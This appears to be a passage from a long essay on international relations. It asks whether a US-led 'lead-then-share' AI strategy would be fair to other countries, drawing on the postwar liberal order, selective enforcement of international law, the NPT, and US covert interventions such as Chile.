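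The postwar liberal order cannot easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other, because the Soviet Union was mostly outside it. Nuclear weapons are a more obvious explanation, and Trachtenberg adds that the two sides eventually reached an understanding to respect each other's power and interests. The order is a more plausible explanation for why France and Germany stopped fighting, although they also had a common enemy and American troops on hand.

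The years after 1991 partly support the order's defenders. The Soviet counterweight was gone, yet the great powers still did not fight one another, and Allison himself attributes this to American dominance. But the dominant power was not itself peaceful. Porter reports that the first two decades after 1989 make up less than 10 percent of American history but 25 percent of the time the country has spent at war.

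Western economies grew very fast after the war, but scholars disagree about how much the order's institutions contributed. Trachtenberg accepts that relatively free trade was an important part of the system, but he doubts that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, did much to bring it about. He cites the economist Douglas Irwin, who found that the treaty did not seem to have freed trade especially quickly in its first decade and described it as a supporting actor in Europe's recovery.

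Porter adds that much of the free trade people now associate with the postwar order dates only from the 1990s. Earlier decades had capital controls and fixed exchange rates. President Reagan, who championed free trade, doubled the share of imports subject to restrictions. This is a stronger objection to popular nostalgia than to Ikenberry, who describes trade in the early order as managed.

One of Porter's own examples helps the defenders. Japan kept exceptionally restrictive trade and currency controls while under American military protection, yet Washington deliberately encouraged the growth of its Asian allies. The United States was sharing real benefits with a country that gave less access than it received. Porter argues that the contest with the Soviet Union made this worthwhile.

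### Did it reach beyond the West?

The order's defenders and critics partly agree about its reach. Ikenberry says that it was not originally global. Paul Staniland, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, says that its core is still transatlantic. In *Misreading the "Liberal Order"* (2018), he complains that people who want to restore the order have forgotten how little of it reached other regions.

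In Asia, the United States worked for years with dictators such as Suharto in Indonesia and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies for long periods while they were American allies. The region had no broad alliance like NATO, and India and Pakistan were never part of the order's core. Human rights and international institutions had little influence in the Middle East. In Africa, Western governments got involved in civil wars, supported authoritarian regimes and demanded economic liberalisation that often backfired.

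Defenders of the postwar order tend to treat American wars and support for dictators as lapses, or as events outside the order. Staniland notes that Deudney and Ikenberry's article does not mention Vietnam, Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya. He doubts that the order can be separated so neatly from such events, because Washington embraced some dictators and helped to push out others, and both policies contributed to the defeat of the Soviet bloc. If he is right, some people outside the order were harmed by policies whose benefits went mostly to its members.

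Outsiders did benefit from the order. South Korea and Taiwan eventually became rich democracies, and after the Cold War, countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America became democratic and joined the world economy. But joining also exposed weak countries to the exceptions to the rules that stronger members made for themselves. During the Clinton administration, for example, American subsidies let rice growers sell their crop at depressed prices in Haiti, Ghana and Indonesia. According to Porter, Clinton later apologised to Haiti for the devastation.

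An Indonesian or Brazilian government deciding whether to trust an American-led AI coalition would learn more from these cases than from the rebuilding of West Germany.

### What allies thought they were joining

Defenders also argue that allies, unlike an empire's subjects, wanted American leadership. There is good evidence that they wanted American protection. Trachtenberg agrees that NATO made the American commitment to Europe deeper and more permanent than a simple promise would have been. He is less sure that Europeans accepted the United States as their leader. French President de Gaulle thought that the Americans were in Europe for their own reasons and that Europeans owed them nothing. Others deferred more often, but Trachtenberg argues that they did so mainly because they feared what Washington might do if they did not. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether allies who deferred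 were willing or just cautious.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in *Principled and pragmatic*, his speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, that countries like Canada had prospered under the rules-based order while knowing that the story about it was "partially false". He said that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, that governments enforced trade rules unevenly, and that how strictly international law applied depended on the identity of the accused and the victim.

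Carney called this fiction useful because American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and ways of settling disputes. So Canada mostly kept quiet about the gap between words and conduct. He compared Canada to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble, though he does not believe it. Carney said the bargain no longer worked because great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon.

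Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that the speech won a standing ovation, at a time of American threats to Greenland. Carney was also promoting a policy of seeking new partners, and Canada had just concluded an agreement with China, so he had reason to stress how much had changed. Still, his claim that the old rules were partly fictional and the benefits real fits the evidence well, and it should make both camps uncomfortable.

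His one remark about AI was that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud-computing companies). Any democratic AI coalition would want Canada as a member, but Canada's leader was already looking for a way to avoid depending on a dominant power for the technology.

### What the precedent can support for AI

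The postwar record shows that a very powerful democracy can share a great deal, for decades, with allies it needs. Kagan and Walt both linked that generosity to the Soviet threat, and so do the order's defenders. Deudney and Ikenberry write that the democracies built the order partly to contain the Soviet Union, that competition had always made liberalism stronger, and that the Soviet collapse removed one of the main reasons for solidarity. They thought renewed rivalry, this time with China, could be good for the order. Their argument therefore fits poorly with a plan that would use AI to end such rivalry.

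Trachtenberg gives an example of how rivalry with the Soviet Union restrained Washington. In late 1950 the United States wanted to rearm West Germany quickly, and it threatened to keep its combat troops out of Europe if the Europeans refused. The Europeans, especially the Germans, refused anyway, and Washington had to change course. West Germany was not an independent state at the time, but the United States could not build a counterweight to Soviet power without it. Trachtenberg credits NATO's rules with little of this restraint, because the United States kept a separate command in Europe so that it could act alone.

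A few countries might have similar weight in an AI coalition, such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold, and even the Dutch might lose their leverage if a leading country with far better AI learned to build the machines itself.

A large economic lead does not seem to have made the United States less generous. Ikenberry and colleagues calculate that in 2006 it produced about a quarter of the world's output, a larger relative economy than that of any leading state in modern history except the United States itself in the early Cold War. Some of its most generous years came in that earlier period, when its lead was greatest. This is encouraging for a plan that seeks only a large economic lead and expects China to remain a serious military power, as it would under Anthropic's 2026 proposal,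 at least at first.

The early lead in atomic weapons is a closer parallel to a decisive strategic advantage, and there the United States shared much less. In 1946 Congress cut off atomic cooperation with Britain, partly out of fear of Soviet spies, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. Atoms for Peace, the programme that Amodei and Aschenbrenner invoke, came four years after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly.

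The years after 1991 offer mixed evidence on whether the United States shares power and wealth when it has no strong rival. Russia is the closest case to what a lead-then-share strategy offers an adversary that stops competing. The American government, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank urged and advised Russia as it rapidly privatised state industries and removed price controls. Porter writes that capital flight, a deep recession, malnutrition and a rise in premature deaths followed. Washington was not solely to blame, since communism had left the economy in a terrible state and Russian officials made many of the decisions. But Russia never received a Marshall Plan, probably in part because nobody needed it as an ally against anyone else.

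A dominant state will sometimes share something valuable with a country that could one day challenge it, as the United States did with China. In the 1990s the United States had no comparable rival, yet President Clinton pushed for China's admission to the World Trade Organization, and access to foreign markets helped China grow rich. The United States was also acting in its own interest, because American companies expected to profit. Many people in Washington now regard the decision as a mistake because it strengthened a potential rival, and a government that agreed would probably share fewer of the benefits of an AI lead.

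## Are the rules of the rules-based order applied selectively?

Most versions of lead-then-share end with the leading countries setting rules for everyone, so other governments have a practical reason to ask whether the countries that wrote earlier rules obeyed them. Carney said at Davos that how those rules were applied depended on who was accused.

### International law and the "rules-based order"

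International law consists mainly of treaties that states have agreed to and customs they accept as binding. A government accused of breaking it can look up the rule, and sometimes a court can settle the matter. Western leaders use "rules-based order" to mean a looser mix of law, institutions and liberal principles, and nobody has published a list of its rules.

Stephen Walt has remarked that using the phrase "rules-based international order" seems to be a job requirement for top American foreign-policy officials. In June 2022 President Biden wrote in the *New York Times* that Russia's war on Ukraine could mark the end of that order. He didn't mention international law, although Russia had plainly broken the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force.

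Some international lawyers think the United States chooses the phrase "rules-based order" deliberately, because vaguer rules make its positions easier to hold. It has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, or the bans on cluster munitions and landmines, so it cannot easily accuse others of breaking them. It also takes an unusually broad view of self-defence, which it used to justify drone killings in Yemen, and it protects Israel from judgments that it passes on other states.

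The choice of phrase may have a more innocent explanation, since European governments often use the two interchangeably and a lot of useful cooperation rests on standards that are not legally binding. Nobody can prove a motive from vocabulary, but the choice has consequences. When the European Union accused Russia of breaching Article 2(4) of the Charter, any government could check the charge against a text that Russia had accepted. American complaints about Chinese conduct in the South China Sea carry less weight because the United States never ratified the relevant treaty, even though it follows most of it in practice.

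Rules for AI could be equally vague, and then nobody could show that a democracy had broken them.

### Who wrote the rules, and for whom?

Postcolonial scholars doubt that international law itself was ever neutral. Antony Anghie argues in *The Evolution of International Law* (2006) that Europeans developed its central idea, sovereignty, partly to deny it to the people they conquered.

His earliest example is Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who insisted that the native peoples of the Americas were rational and so had rights under a universal natural law. But he argued that the same law gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade in native lands. If the inhabitants tried to keep them out, that was an act of war, and Spain could respond with conquest.

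By the nineteenth century, European lawyers had made "civilised" government the test of sovereignty. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, asked in 1894 whether native peoples could provide a government under which Europeans could live as they did at home. A society that failed the test could not legally object to losing its land, yet lawyers still treated its chiefs as competent to sign the land away. Even Siam, which no European power colonised, had to let foreigners there live under the laws of their home countries.

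Anghie uses the term "dynamic of difference" for a recurring pattern in which lawyers describe a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples, then write doctrines that justify intervention to close it. He thinks the war on terror followed the same pattern. Amodei's 2024 plan to draw other countries towards democracy resembles it only partly, because the plan sorts governments by how they rule rather than peoples by race, and a government can change how it rules.

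The colonial origins of a law do not determine its effects today. Anti-colonial movements used sovereignty and self-determination to win independence, and small states are now among the most committed defenders of both. Modirzadeh, a legal scholar, criticises the postcolonial school for having no method for representing the voices of the Global South and for its ambivalence towards the states there. Those states' governments mostly ask for the law to bind powerful states too, not for it to be abandoned.

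Acharya (2017), in *After Liberal Hegemony*, agrees with Staniland that the American-led order hardly reached beyond the West for much of its history, but he does not conclude that outsiders want to destroy it. He cites a 2016 Pew survey in which 60 percent of Chinese and 52 percent of Indian respondents thought involvement in the global economy was good, compared with 44 percent of Americans. But he expects rising powers to distrust any new Western scheme unless they get more say in existing institutions, and an AI coalition designed in Washington could face the same distrust.

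Parmar (2018), in *The US-led liberal order*, goes further and calls the order a "class-based, elitist hegemony" with racial and colonial assumptions built into it. Some of his evidence goes back to President Woodrow Wilson, whose ideas inspired liberal internationalism. Wilson segregated the American civil service and opposed Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations charter. Parmar argues that such thinking survived, mostly unconsciously, after open racism became embarrassing, and that American leaders extended the order by making foreign elites their partners.

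He tests this on South Korea and China, which defenders count as successes, and argues that in China the order accommodated the ruling elite and its business allies rather than ordinary people. Inequality in China is high, but hundreds of millions of Chinese people left extreme poverty during the same decades, so the strong form of his claim looks wrong. The weaker form, that a dominant state tends to bargain with whoever holds power and lets them divide the gains, is much more plausible. It would apply to AI benefits too, since a promise to share with a country usually means sharing with its government.

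### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can prosecute citizens of any country for crimes committed on a member country's territory. The US government says the court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined, such as the United States and Israel.

Neither Russia nor the United States is a member of the International Criminal Court. In March 2022 the US Senate unanimously passed a resolution encouraging other countries to take Russian war crimes to the court. A year later, the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and Biden called it justified. When it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, Biden called them outrageous.

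These cases differ legally because the court treats Palestine as a member state, while the United States does not recognise it as a state. But this difference cannot explain American policy on Afghanistan, an undisputed state that joined the court in 2003. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation that included possible crimes by American forces there. Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021.

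The second Trump administration resumed sanctions in February 2025, starting with Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan. In August it added two judges and two deputy prosecutors, accusing them of pursuing Americans or Israelis "without the consent of either nation", the Washington Examiner reported in *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*. By the end of the year, it had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

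In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to take the International Criminal Court apart "brick by brick, if necessary", according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). The administration sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, in August. On 9 October, two days after Rubio had seemed to praise the rule of law in a speech in front of the Acropolis, it sanctioned the whole court. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the order cut the court off from dollars, American banks and American technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Denmark and the Netherlands objected in the name of the "rules-based international system".

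In November Rubio told a conference of conservative lawyers that if anyone tried to enforce the International Criminal Court's decrees on Americans, the United States would probably answer with the words of the Roman general Pompey: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords." In *Inside the Trump Administration's War on the International Criminal Court*, Gate (2026) interprets this as a threat of military force.

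This position is in one way less hypocritical than Biden's, because the Trump administration no longer praises the court for charging an enemy. Tom Dannenbaum, a Stanford law professor, argued in Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?* (2026) that the administration had gone beyond breaking international law and was attacking the framework itself. Critics of double standards wanted the United States to apply the rules to its friends, but the administration has instead removed the inconsistency by rejecting the court altogether.

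The court had serious troubles of its own. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* (2026) notes that by July its prosecutor was suspended and its courtrooms had been mostly empty for months. Still, the sanctions suggest a problem for any future body meant to judge a dominant AI power. The court needed American banks and software to function, and an AI inspectorate might well need the dominant power's own models for its inspections.

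### Ukraine and Gaza

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are natural to compare because Western governments had to respond to both within two years. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, armed Ukraine and supported prosecutions. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel fought a war in Gaza that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. The United States kept supplying Israel with weapons, and by September 2025 it had vetoed six Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire or a humanitarian pause.

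Defenders of the different treatment point out that Russia attacked a neighbour that had not attacked it, while Israel was responding to a massacre. That is a good reason to judge the two countries' decisions to go to war differently, but it doesn't justify a different standard for how each country fought, because the laws of war protect civilians regardless of who started the war.

In October 2022 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply war crimes, and said that depriving people of water and heating was terror. A year later, Israel announced a complete siege of Gaza, with no electricity, food or fuel. Von der Leyen's first statements stressed Israel's right to defend itself, while Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that some Israeli decisions were contrary to international law.

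As Borrell's remark shows, Western governments did not all act alike. Spain, Ireland and Norway recognised a Palestinian state in May 2024, and Britain suspended some arms export licences that September. But France suggested that Netanyahu had immunity from the ICC warrant, although it had supported the one for Putin.

Votes in the UN General Assembly give a rough measure of opinion elsewhere. In March 2022, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. In December 2023, 153 demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, while the United States and nine others voted against. Brazil and Indonesia voted for both resolutions. Governments like theirs could oppose Russia's invasion and still notice that the West acted differently in the two cases, and they could reasonably expect enforcement of AI rules to depend on who broke them.

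### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear case matters most for AI because proponents chose it as their precedent. Aschenbrenner cites Atoms for Peace, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the treaty's inspectors.

The NPT, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. They receive access to civilian nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

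The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have only partly kept their Article VI promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia made deep cuts as the Cold War ended. But none of the five has disarmed, all are modernising their weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The United States argues that Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held unanimously that the duty is both to pursue and to conclude such negotiations.

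In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. Until then, states without the bomb could threaten to let it lapse. Afterwards, they could only complain, or leave and face the consequences. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but every country that had them stayed away from the talks. Countries that accepted a permanent AI settlement would lose their leverage in the same way, and probably faster.

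India refused the bargain and never joined the NPT. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later barred nuclear sales to most states that did not open all their facilities to inspection.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from that rule under strong American pressure. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and American companies wanted contracts. India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. It had broken no treaty, and it had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. But it kept its weapons and still got the civilian technology that other countries had given up the bomb to get. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not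 get it, but China kept building reactors there.

Even so, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably made most countries safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them now. A state without the bomb benefits when its neighbours don't have it either, whatever the great powers do about disarmament. This is the best argument for using the NPT as a model, and it would also apply to AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon. It applies much less well to AI that does research, runs factories or treats patients, because a country gains little when its neighbours lack those things.

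The terms of the lead-then-share plans would also be more unequal on paper than those of the NPT, which many of its members already consider unfair. Other countries would renounce the most powerful systems, but the plans contain no counterpart to Article VI that would commit the leader to work towards giving up its own.

### Who gets to write the rules for AI?

Scholars have extended the postcolonial argument to AI in two main ways. One argument concerns political exclusion and has better evidence, and the other is economic. In the economic argument, Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" to describe American companies' ownership of the software, hardware and networks that other countries depend on. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to compare how companies take data from people's lives with how empires took land.

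The comparison is strained, since people who use a free app have not been conquered and get something useful from it. But the dependence and the unequal division of work are real. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI's safety filters.

Many countries have been excluded from international efforts to govern AI. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

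Small groups can move faster, and most of those 118 countries had no advanced AI to regulate, but they will still have to live with the rules. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization in 1994, rich countries won worldwide protection for intellectual property, which they mostly owned, despite opposition from developing countries.

The UN has since widened access to discussions of AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. But neither body can make binding rules, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI, the part of the lead-then-share plans that other governments have most reason to fear. At the Security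 Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

### Are selective rules better than none?

John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under President George W. Bush, thinks the rules are applied selectively. In *The ICC Has Real Flaws*, Bellinger (2026) argues that Rubio offers no other way to prosecute atrocities that would go unpunished without the court, and that decades of policy under both parties treated an imperfect court as better than none. This is hard to dispute for victims, because a parent whose child was deported by Russian officials is no better off if the court drops the case because it cannot reach an American.

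Weaker states know that strong states often escape international law, but they keep using it, evidently because they think the rules are worth having anyway. Reset DOC's *Is “International Law” Dead?* points to a sharp rise in cases at the International Court of Justice, and to the fact that most governments still give legal reasons, however absurd, for what they do. Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar in 2019, South Africa brought one against Israel in 2023, and Vanuatu led the campaign that produced the court's 2025 opinion on climate change.

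Other powers are selective too, so replacing American leadership with someone else's would not make the law apply evenly. Chinese officials say that rules must apply to everyone, but China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. South Africa abstained when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A smaller state may have little recourse if the dominant power itself breaks the rules. Nicaragua won a case at the International Court of Justice in 1986 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua could still turn to the Soviet Union for arms and aid. A decisive American lead in AI would probably remove that option.

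## Does democracy at home restrain a state abroad?

If other countries can't stop a dominant power, its own citizens might. Most arguments for a democratic lead in AI rely on some form of this hope. A government that must win elections, obey courts and tolerate a free press should find it harder to mistreat foreigners than one that answers to nobody. But foreigners can't vote in its elections, so this check works only if voters at home learn what their government is doing and object to it.

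### The democratic peace

The best evidence for this hope is that democracies have hardly ever gone to war with each other. In 1964, Dean Babst searched a standard list of wars for any in which both sides had freely elected governments, and found none. Scholars argued about the pattern for years, partly because democracies were rare before 1945 and a war between any two countries is rare anyway. But *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2026), a review from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that most studies find the pattern holds, including recent ones with better statistics and newer data.

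The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. Most scholars think democracies fight autocracies about as readily as autocracies fight each other. The finding might therefore reassure Germany or Japan that a dominant America would not invade them, but it gives no such reassurance to China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

Theorists have three main explanations for why democracies rarely fight each other. The first is based on norms. Politicians who settle disputes at home by bargaining and voting expect to do the same with other democracies. The second is based on checks and balances, since a leader who wants a war has to persuade a legislature and the public that will fund and fight it. The third, selectorate theory, assumes only that leaders want to stay in office. A democratic leader needs the support of too large a part of the population to buy off with private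 favours, so the leader needs policies that succeed. Such leaders avoid wars they might lose, including wars against other democracies, whose leaders have the same reason to fight hard.

Covert action, in which a government hides its role, helps distinguish between these explanations. If norms restrain a democracy, they should do so in secret as well as in public, whereas voters and legislatures can only check what they know about. Under selectorate theory, a leader could try a secret operation that will probably work, or one whose failure nobody will hear about.

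### Counting secret interventions

O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, counted 64 covert and six overt American campaigns to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She required at least three primary documents for each case. She treated all the operations against a country over a period as one campaign, so the Bay of Pigs invasion and the plots to assassinate Fidel Castro count once.

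The covert campaigns mostly failed. They brought an American-backed government to power 25 times (39 percent), while the overt ones succeeded in four cases out of six. Covert results varied by method. Aid to armed dissidents worked in only four of 35 attempts, but nine of 13 coup attempts removed their target. The American-backed party won in 12 of the 16 cases where Washington secretly tried to influence elections, though many of those parties were already ahead in the polls.

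The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert campaigns. In at least six, it tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. It also encouraged democracy in about one campaign in eight. O'Rourke concludes that American officials were pragmatic and supported whoever seemed likely to share their interests.

Her statistical analysis found that the governments easiest to overthrow covertly were those of weak states, democracies and American allies. This counts against the view that being a democracy protects a country from other democracies. Open politics may even have helped the intervener, because competing parties and a free press give outsiders more people to fund.

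The later effects were mostly bad. O'Rourke compared the targets with similar countries the United States had left alone, and found they were less likely to be democratic afterwards and more likely to suffer civil wars and mass killings. About half of the governments that came to power this way later lost it violently. In Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable 13-3*, several scholars who admire the book ask why rational leaders kept using a method that usually failed. Rovner suggests that leaders may gamble on long shots if they expect to escape the blame. If so, secrecy made the policy worse as well as less accountable, because voters couldn't punish leaders for failures they didn't know about.

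But the secret often got out. In more than 70 percent of the campaigns, somebody publicly accused the United States at the time. People in the target country might know roughly what was happening, while Americans heard an accusation and an official denial.

Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted 117 costly attempts by the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000, or about one for every nine competitive national elections. The United States made 81 of these attempts and Moscow made 36. Almost two-thirds were kept secret from the target country's public before the vote. In 72 cases the target was already fully democratic by the standard measure political scientists use, and in 43 of those it had the highest possible score.

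Some of these operations involved only money, but in the Philippines in 1953 American agents drugged a candidate just before a major press conference. Levin also compared results across 698 elections in 121 countries, controlling for factors such as economic growth, and estimated that intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points. A swing of that size from winner to loser would have changed the result in seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012. The estimate may be a little off if great powers tend to intervene where they already expect to do well.

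The American total is more than twice the Soviet one, but this doesn't show that the Soviet Union was more restrained. It had abolished competitive elections in some countries, so it had no need to influence them there, and it sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Levin's American total also excludes coups such as those in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, as he pointed out in an interview with WXXI News (2016).

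Secrecy distorts both datasets. A successful covert operation may stay hidden, so the known cases could include too many failures. O'Rourke thinks this problem is real but small, because the CIA compiled internal lists of its own misdeeds and none of them contains a case that she missed. The datasets also use different standards of evidence. She could not confirm with documents that the United States had interfered in Philippine elections in the 1950s, while Levin, who also accepts reliable testimony and first-rate journalism, includes the 1953 case.

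Uneven evidence distorts comparisons between countries even more, because it tends to make a democracy look worse than an autocracy that behaved in the same way. Researchers know a lot about American operations because Congress investigated them and the government later declassified the files. They know about Soviet ones largely because Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, smuggled 12 years of notes on secret files to the West. Nobody has done the same for China, so Levin left it out, although he says China has used the method.

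### Chile, 1964 to 1973

Chile is the most useful single case because it had been a stable democracy for decades and because the American documents are unusually full.

In 1964 the CIA spent about $3 million to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist, from winning Chile's presidency. It paid for more than half of the campaign of his opponent, Eduardo Frei, who won easily. American help apparently included smuggling in frozen meat to relieve a shortage before the vote.

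Six years later, on 4 September 1970, Allende came first in a three-way race with a little over 36 percent. No candidate had a majority, so the Chilean Congress had to choose, and by custom it chose whoever had come first. On 15 September President Nixon told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to stop Allende from taking office and to make the Chilean economy "scream". The CIA then tried to persuade Chilean politicians to block Allende in Congress, and it looked for officers willing to carry out a coup. Nixon ordered the agency to keep the coup effort secret from the State Department, the Defense Department and his own ambassador in Santiago.

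The main obstacle to a coup was General René Schneider, the head of the army, who insisted that soldiers must respect the constitution. The CIA gave submachine guns to one group of officers who planned to kidnap him. On 22 October a different group shot him during a kidnapping attempt. The agency had also dealt with this group and had recently told it to wait. Schneider died three days later. The killing strengthened support for the constitution, and Congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35.

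The United States spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile during Salvador Allende's presidency. The National Security Archive's *Showdown in Santiago* describes a five-part CIA programme that included building contacts in the armed forces, dividing Allende's coalition, and funding opposition parties and media. Washington also restricted credit to Chile. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. His government killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people.

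How much of this the United States caused remains in dispute. Lockhart argues in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?* that the CIA's election operations were only modestly effective, and that shifting alliances among Chilean parties explain the results better. The Senate committee that investigated in 1975 found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the 1973 coup. Jack Devine, who served with the CIA in Santiago, has claimed that the agency was trying to protect Chile's democratic institutions from Allende. Kornbluh (2014), who has spent years getting the files released, rejects that account. Devine's claim is more plausible for the aid to opposition parties and newspapers than for 1970, when Nixon wanted to keep the winner of a lawful election from taking office.

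The question of restraint depends more on whether anything in Washington stopped the operation than on whether it worked. Neither the ambassador nor the public knew about the coup plan. In February 1973 a senator asked Helms under oath whether the CIA had tried to overthrow the Chilean government, and he said no. He later pleaded no contest to failing to testify fully, and the court fined him $2,000.

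### Does Chile refute the democratic peace?

Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, used declassified documents on Chile from 1970 to 1973 to test all three explanations. They found the case highly inconsistent with the explanations based on norms and on checks and balances, because American leaders did not treat a fellow democracy as entitled to peaceful dealings and American institutions did not restrain them. Selectorate theory did better, but they still had doubts about it. The theory predicts that elected leaders will avoid operations that are unlikely to succeed and likely to become public if they fail, and the covert operations in Chile carried both risks.

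*Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* summarises several replies from defenders of the democratic peace. They say that the targets of American covert action were not stable, long-established democracies, and that covert action falls short of war as researchers usually define it (a common threshold is 1,000 battle deaths). The first reply may be fair for Guatemala, which had been holding free elections for less than a decade when the CIA helped to overthrow its president, but it fails for Chile. The second is correct and leaves the statistical finding intact, but it does not lessen the harm that covert action did to Chileans.

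Duck of Minerva's *Debating Covert Intervention and the Democratic Peace* (2015) sets out Michael Poznansky's argument that democracies covertly attack another democracy when they expect it to break down, and hold back when they expect it to last. This may well describe what American officials believed about Chile under Allende. But if he is right, a democracy's safety depends on a private forecast by a foreign government that has an obvious interest in the conclusion. That government's intervention may also help cause the breakdown it predicted.

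Others take the secrecy as a sign that voters matter. Crandall, Cox and colleagues, in *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace*, argue that democracies act covertly against other democracies because their publics would regard an open attack as illegitimate. The argument has some merit, since Nixon could not have sent the Marines to Santiago in 1970 without an uproar. Voters probably rule out the worst options, but they seem to care less about milder ones. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), a profile of Levin, reports surveys in which citizens did not object to their own government meddling in foreign elections.

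The Chile case limits the democratic peace thesis without refuting it. Open war between democracies remains extremely rare, but the explanations based on norms and institutions, which would be the most reassuring about a dominant democracy, did poorly in this test. Selectorate theory did better, but it attributes restraint to leaders' fear of failure. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to fear failure, at least against weak countries, so the theory would predict less restraint.

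### The Cold War, exposure and reform

Defenders often attribute these operations to the Cold War. American officials feared, usually sincerely, that a left-wing government would join the Soviet camp, and the Soviet Union was running operations of its own. Policymakers have also justified electoral interventions by claiming that the other side was intervening too, but Levin found that the two powers backed opposing sides in only seven elections. O'Rourke classes 18 of the covert efforts as "hegemonic", meaning they aimed to keep countries in the western hemisphere subordinate to the United States, and she traces that aim to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823. Those operations also had Cold War motives, since the officials involved disagreed about how close leaders such as Allende were to Moscow.

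The better defence is that American institutions eventually worked. In September 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed the CIA's operations in Chile, and Congress soon required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to congressional committees. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the agencies and published much of what it found. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976, and both houses set up permanent intelligence committees. Nothing like this happened in the Soviet Union.

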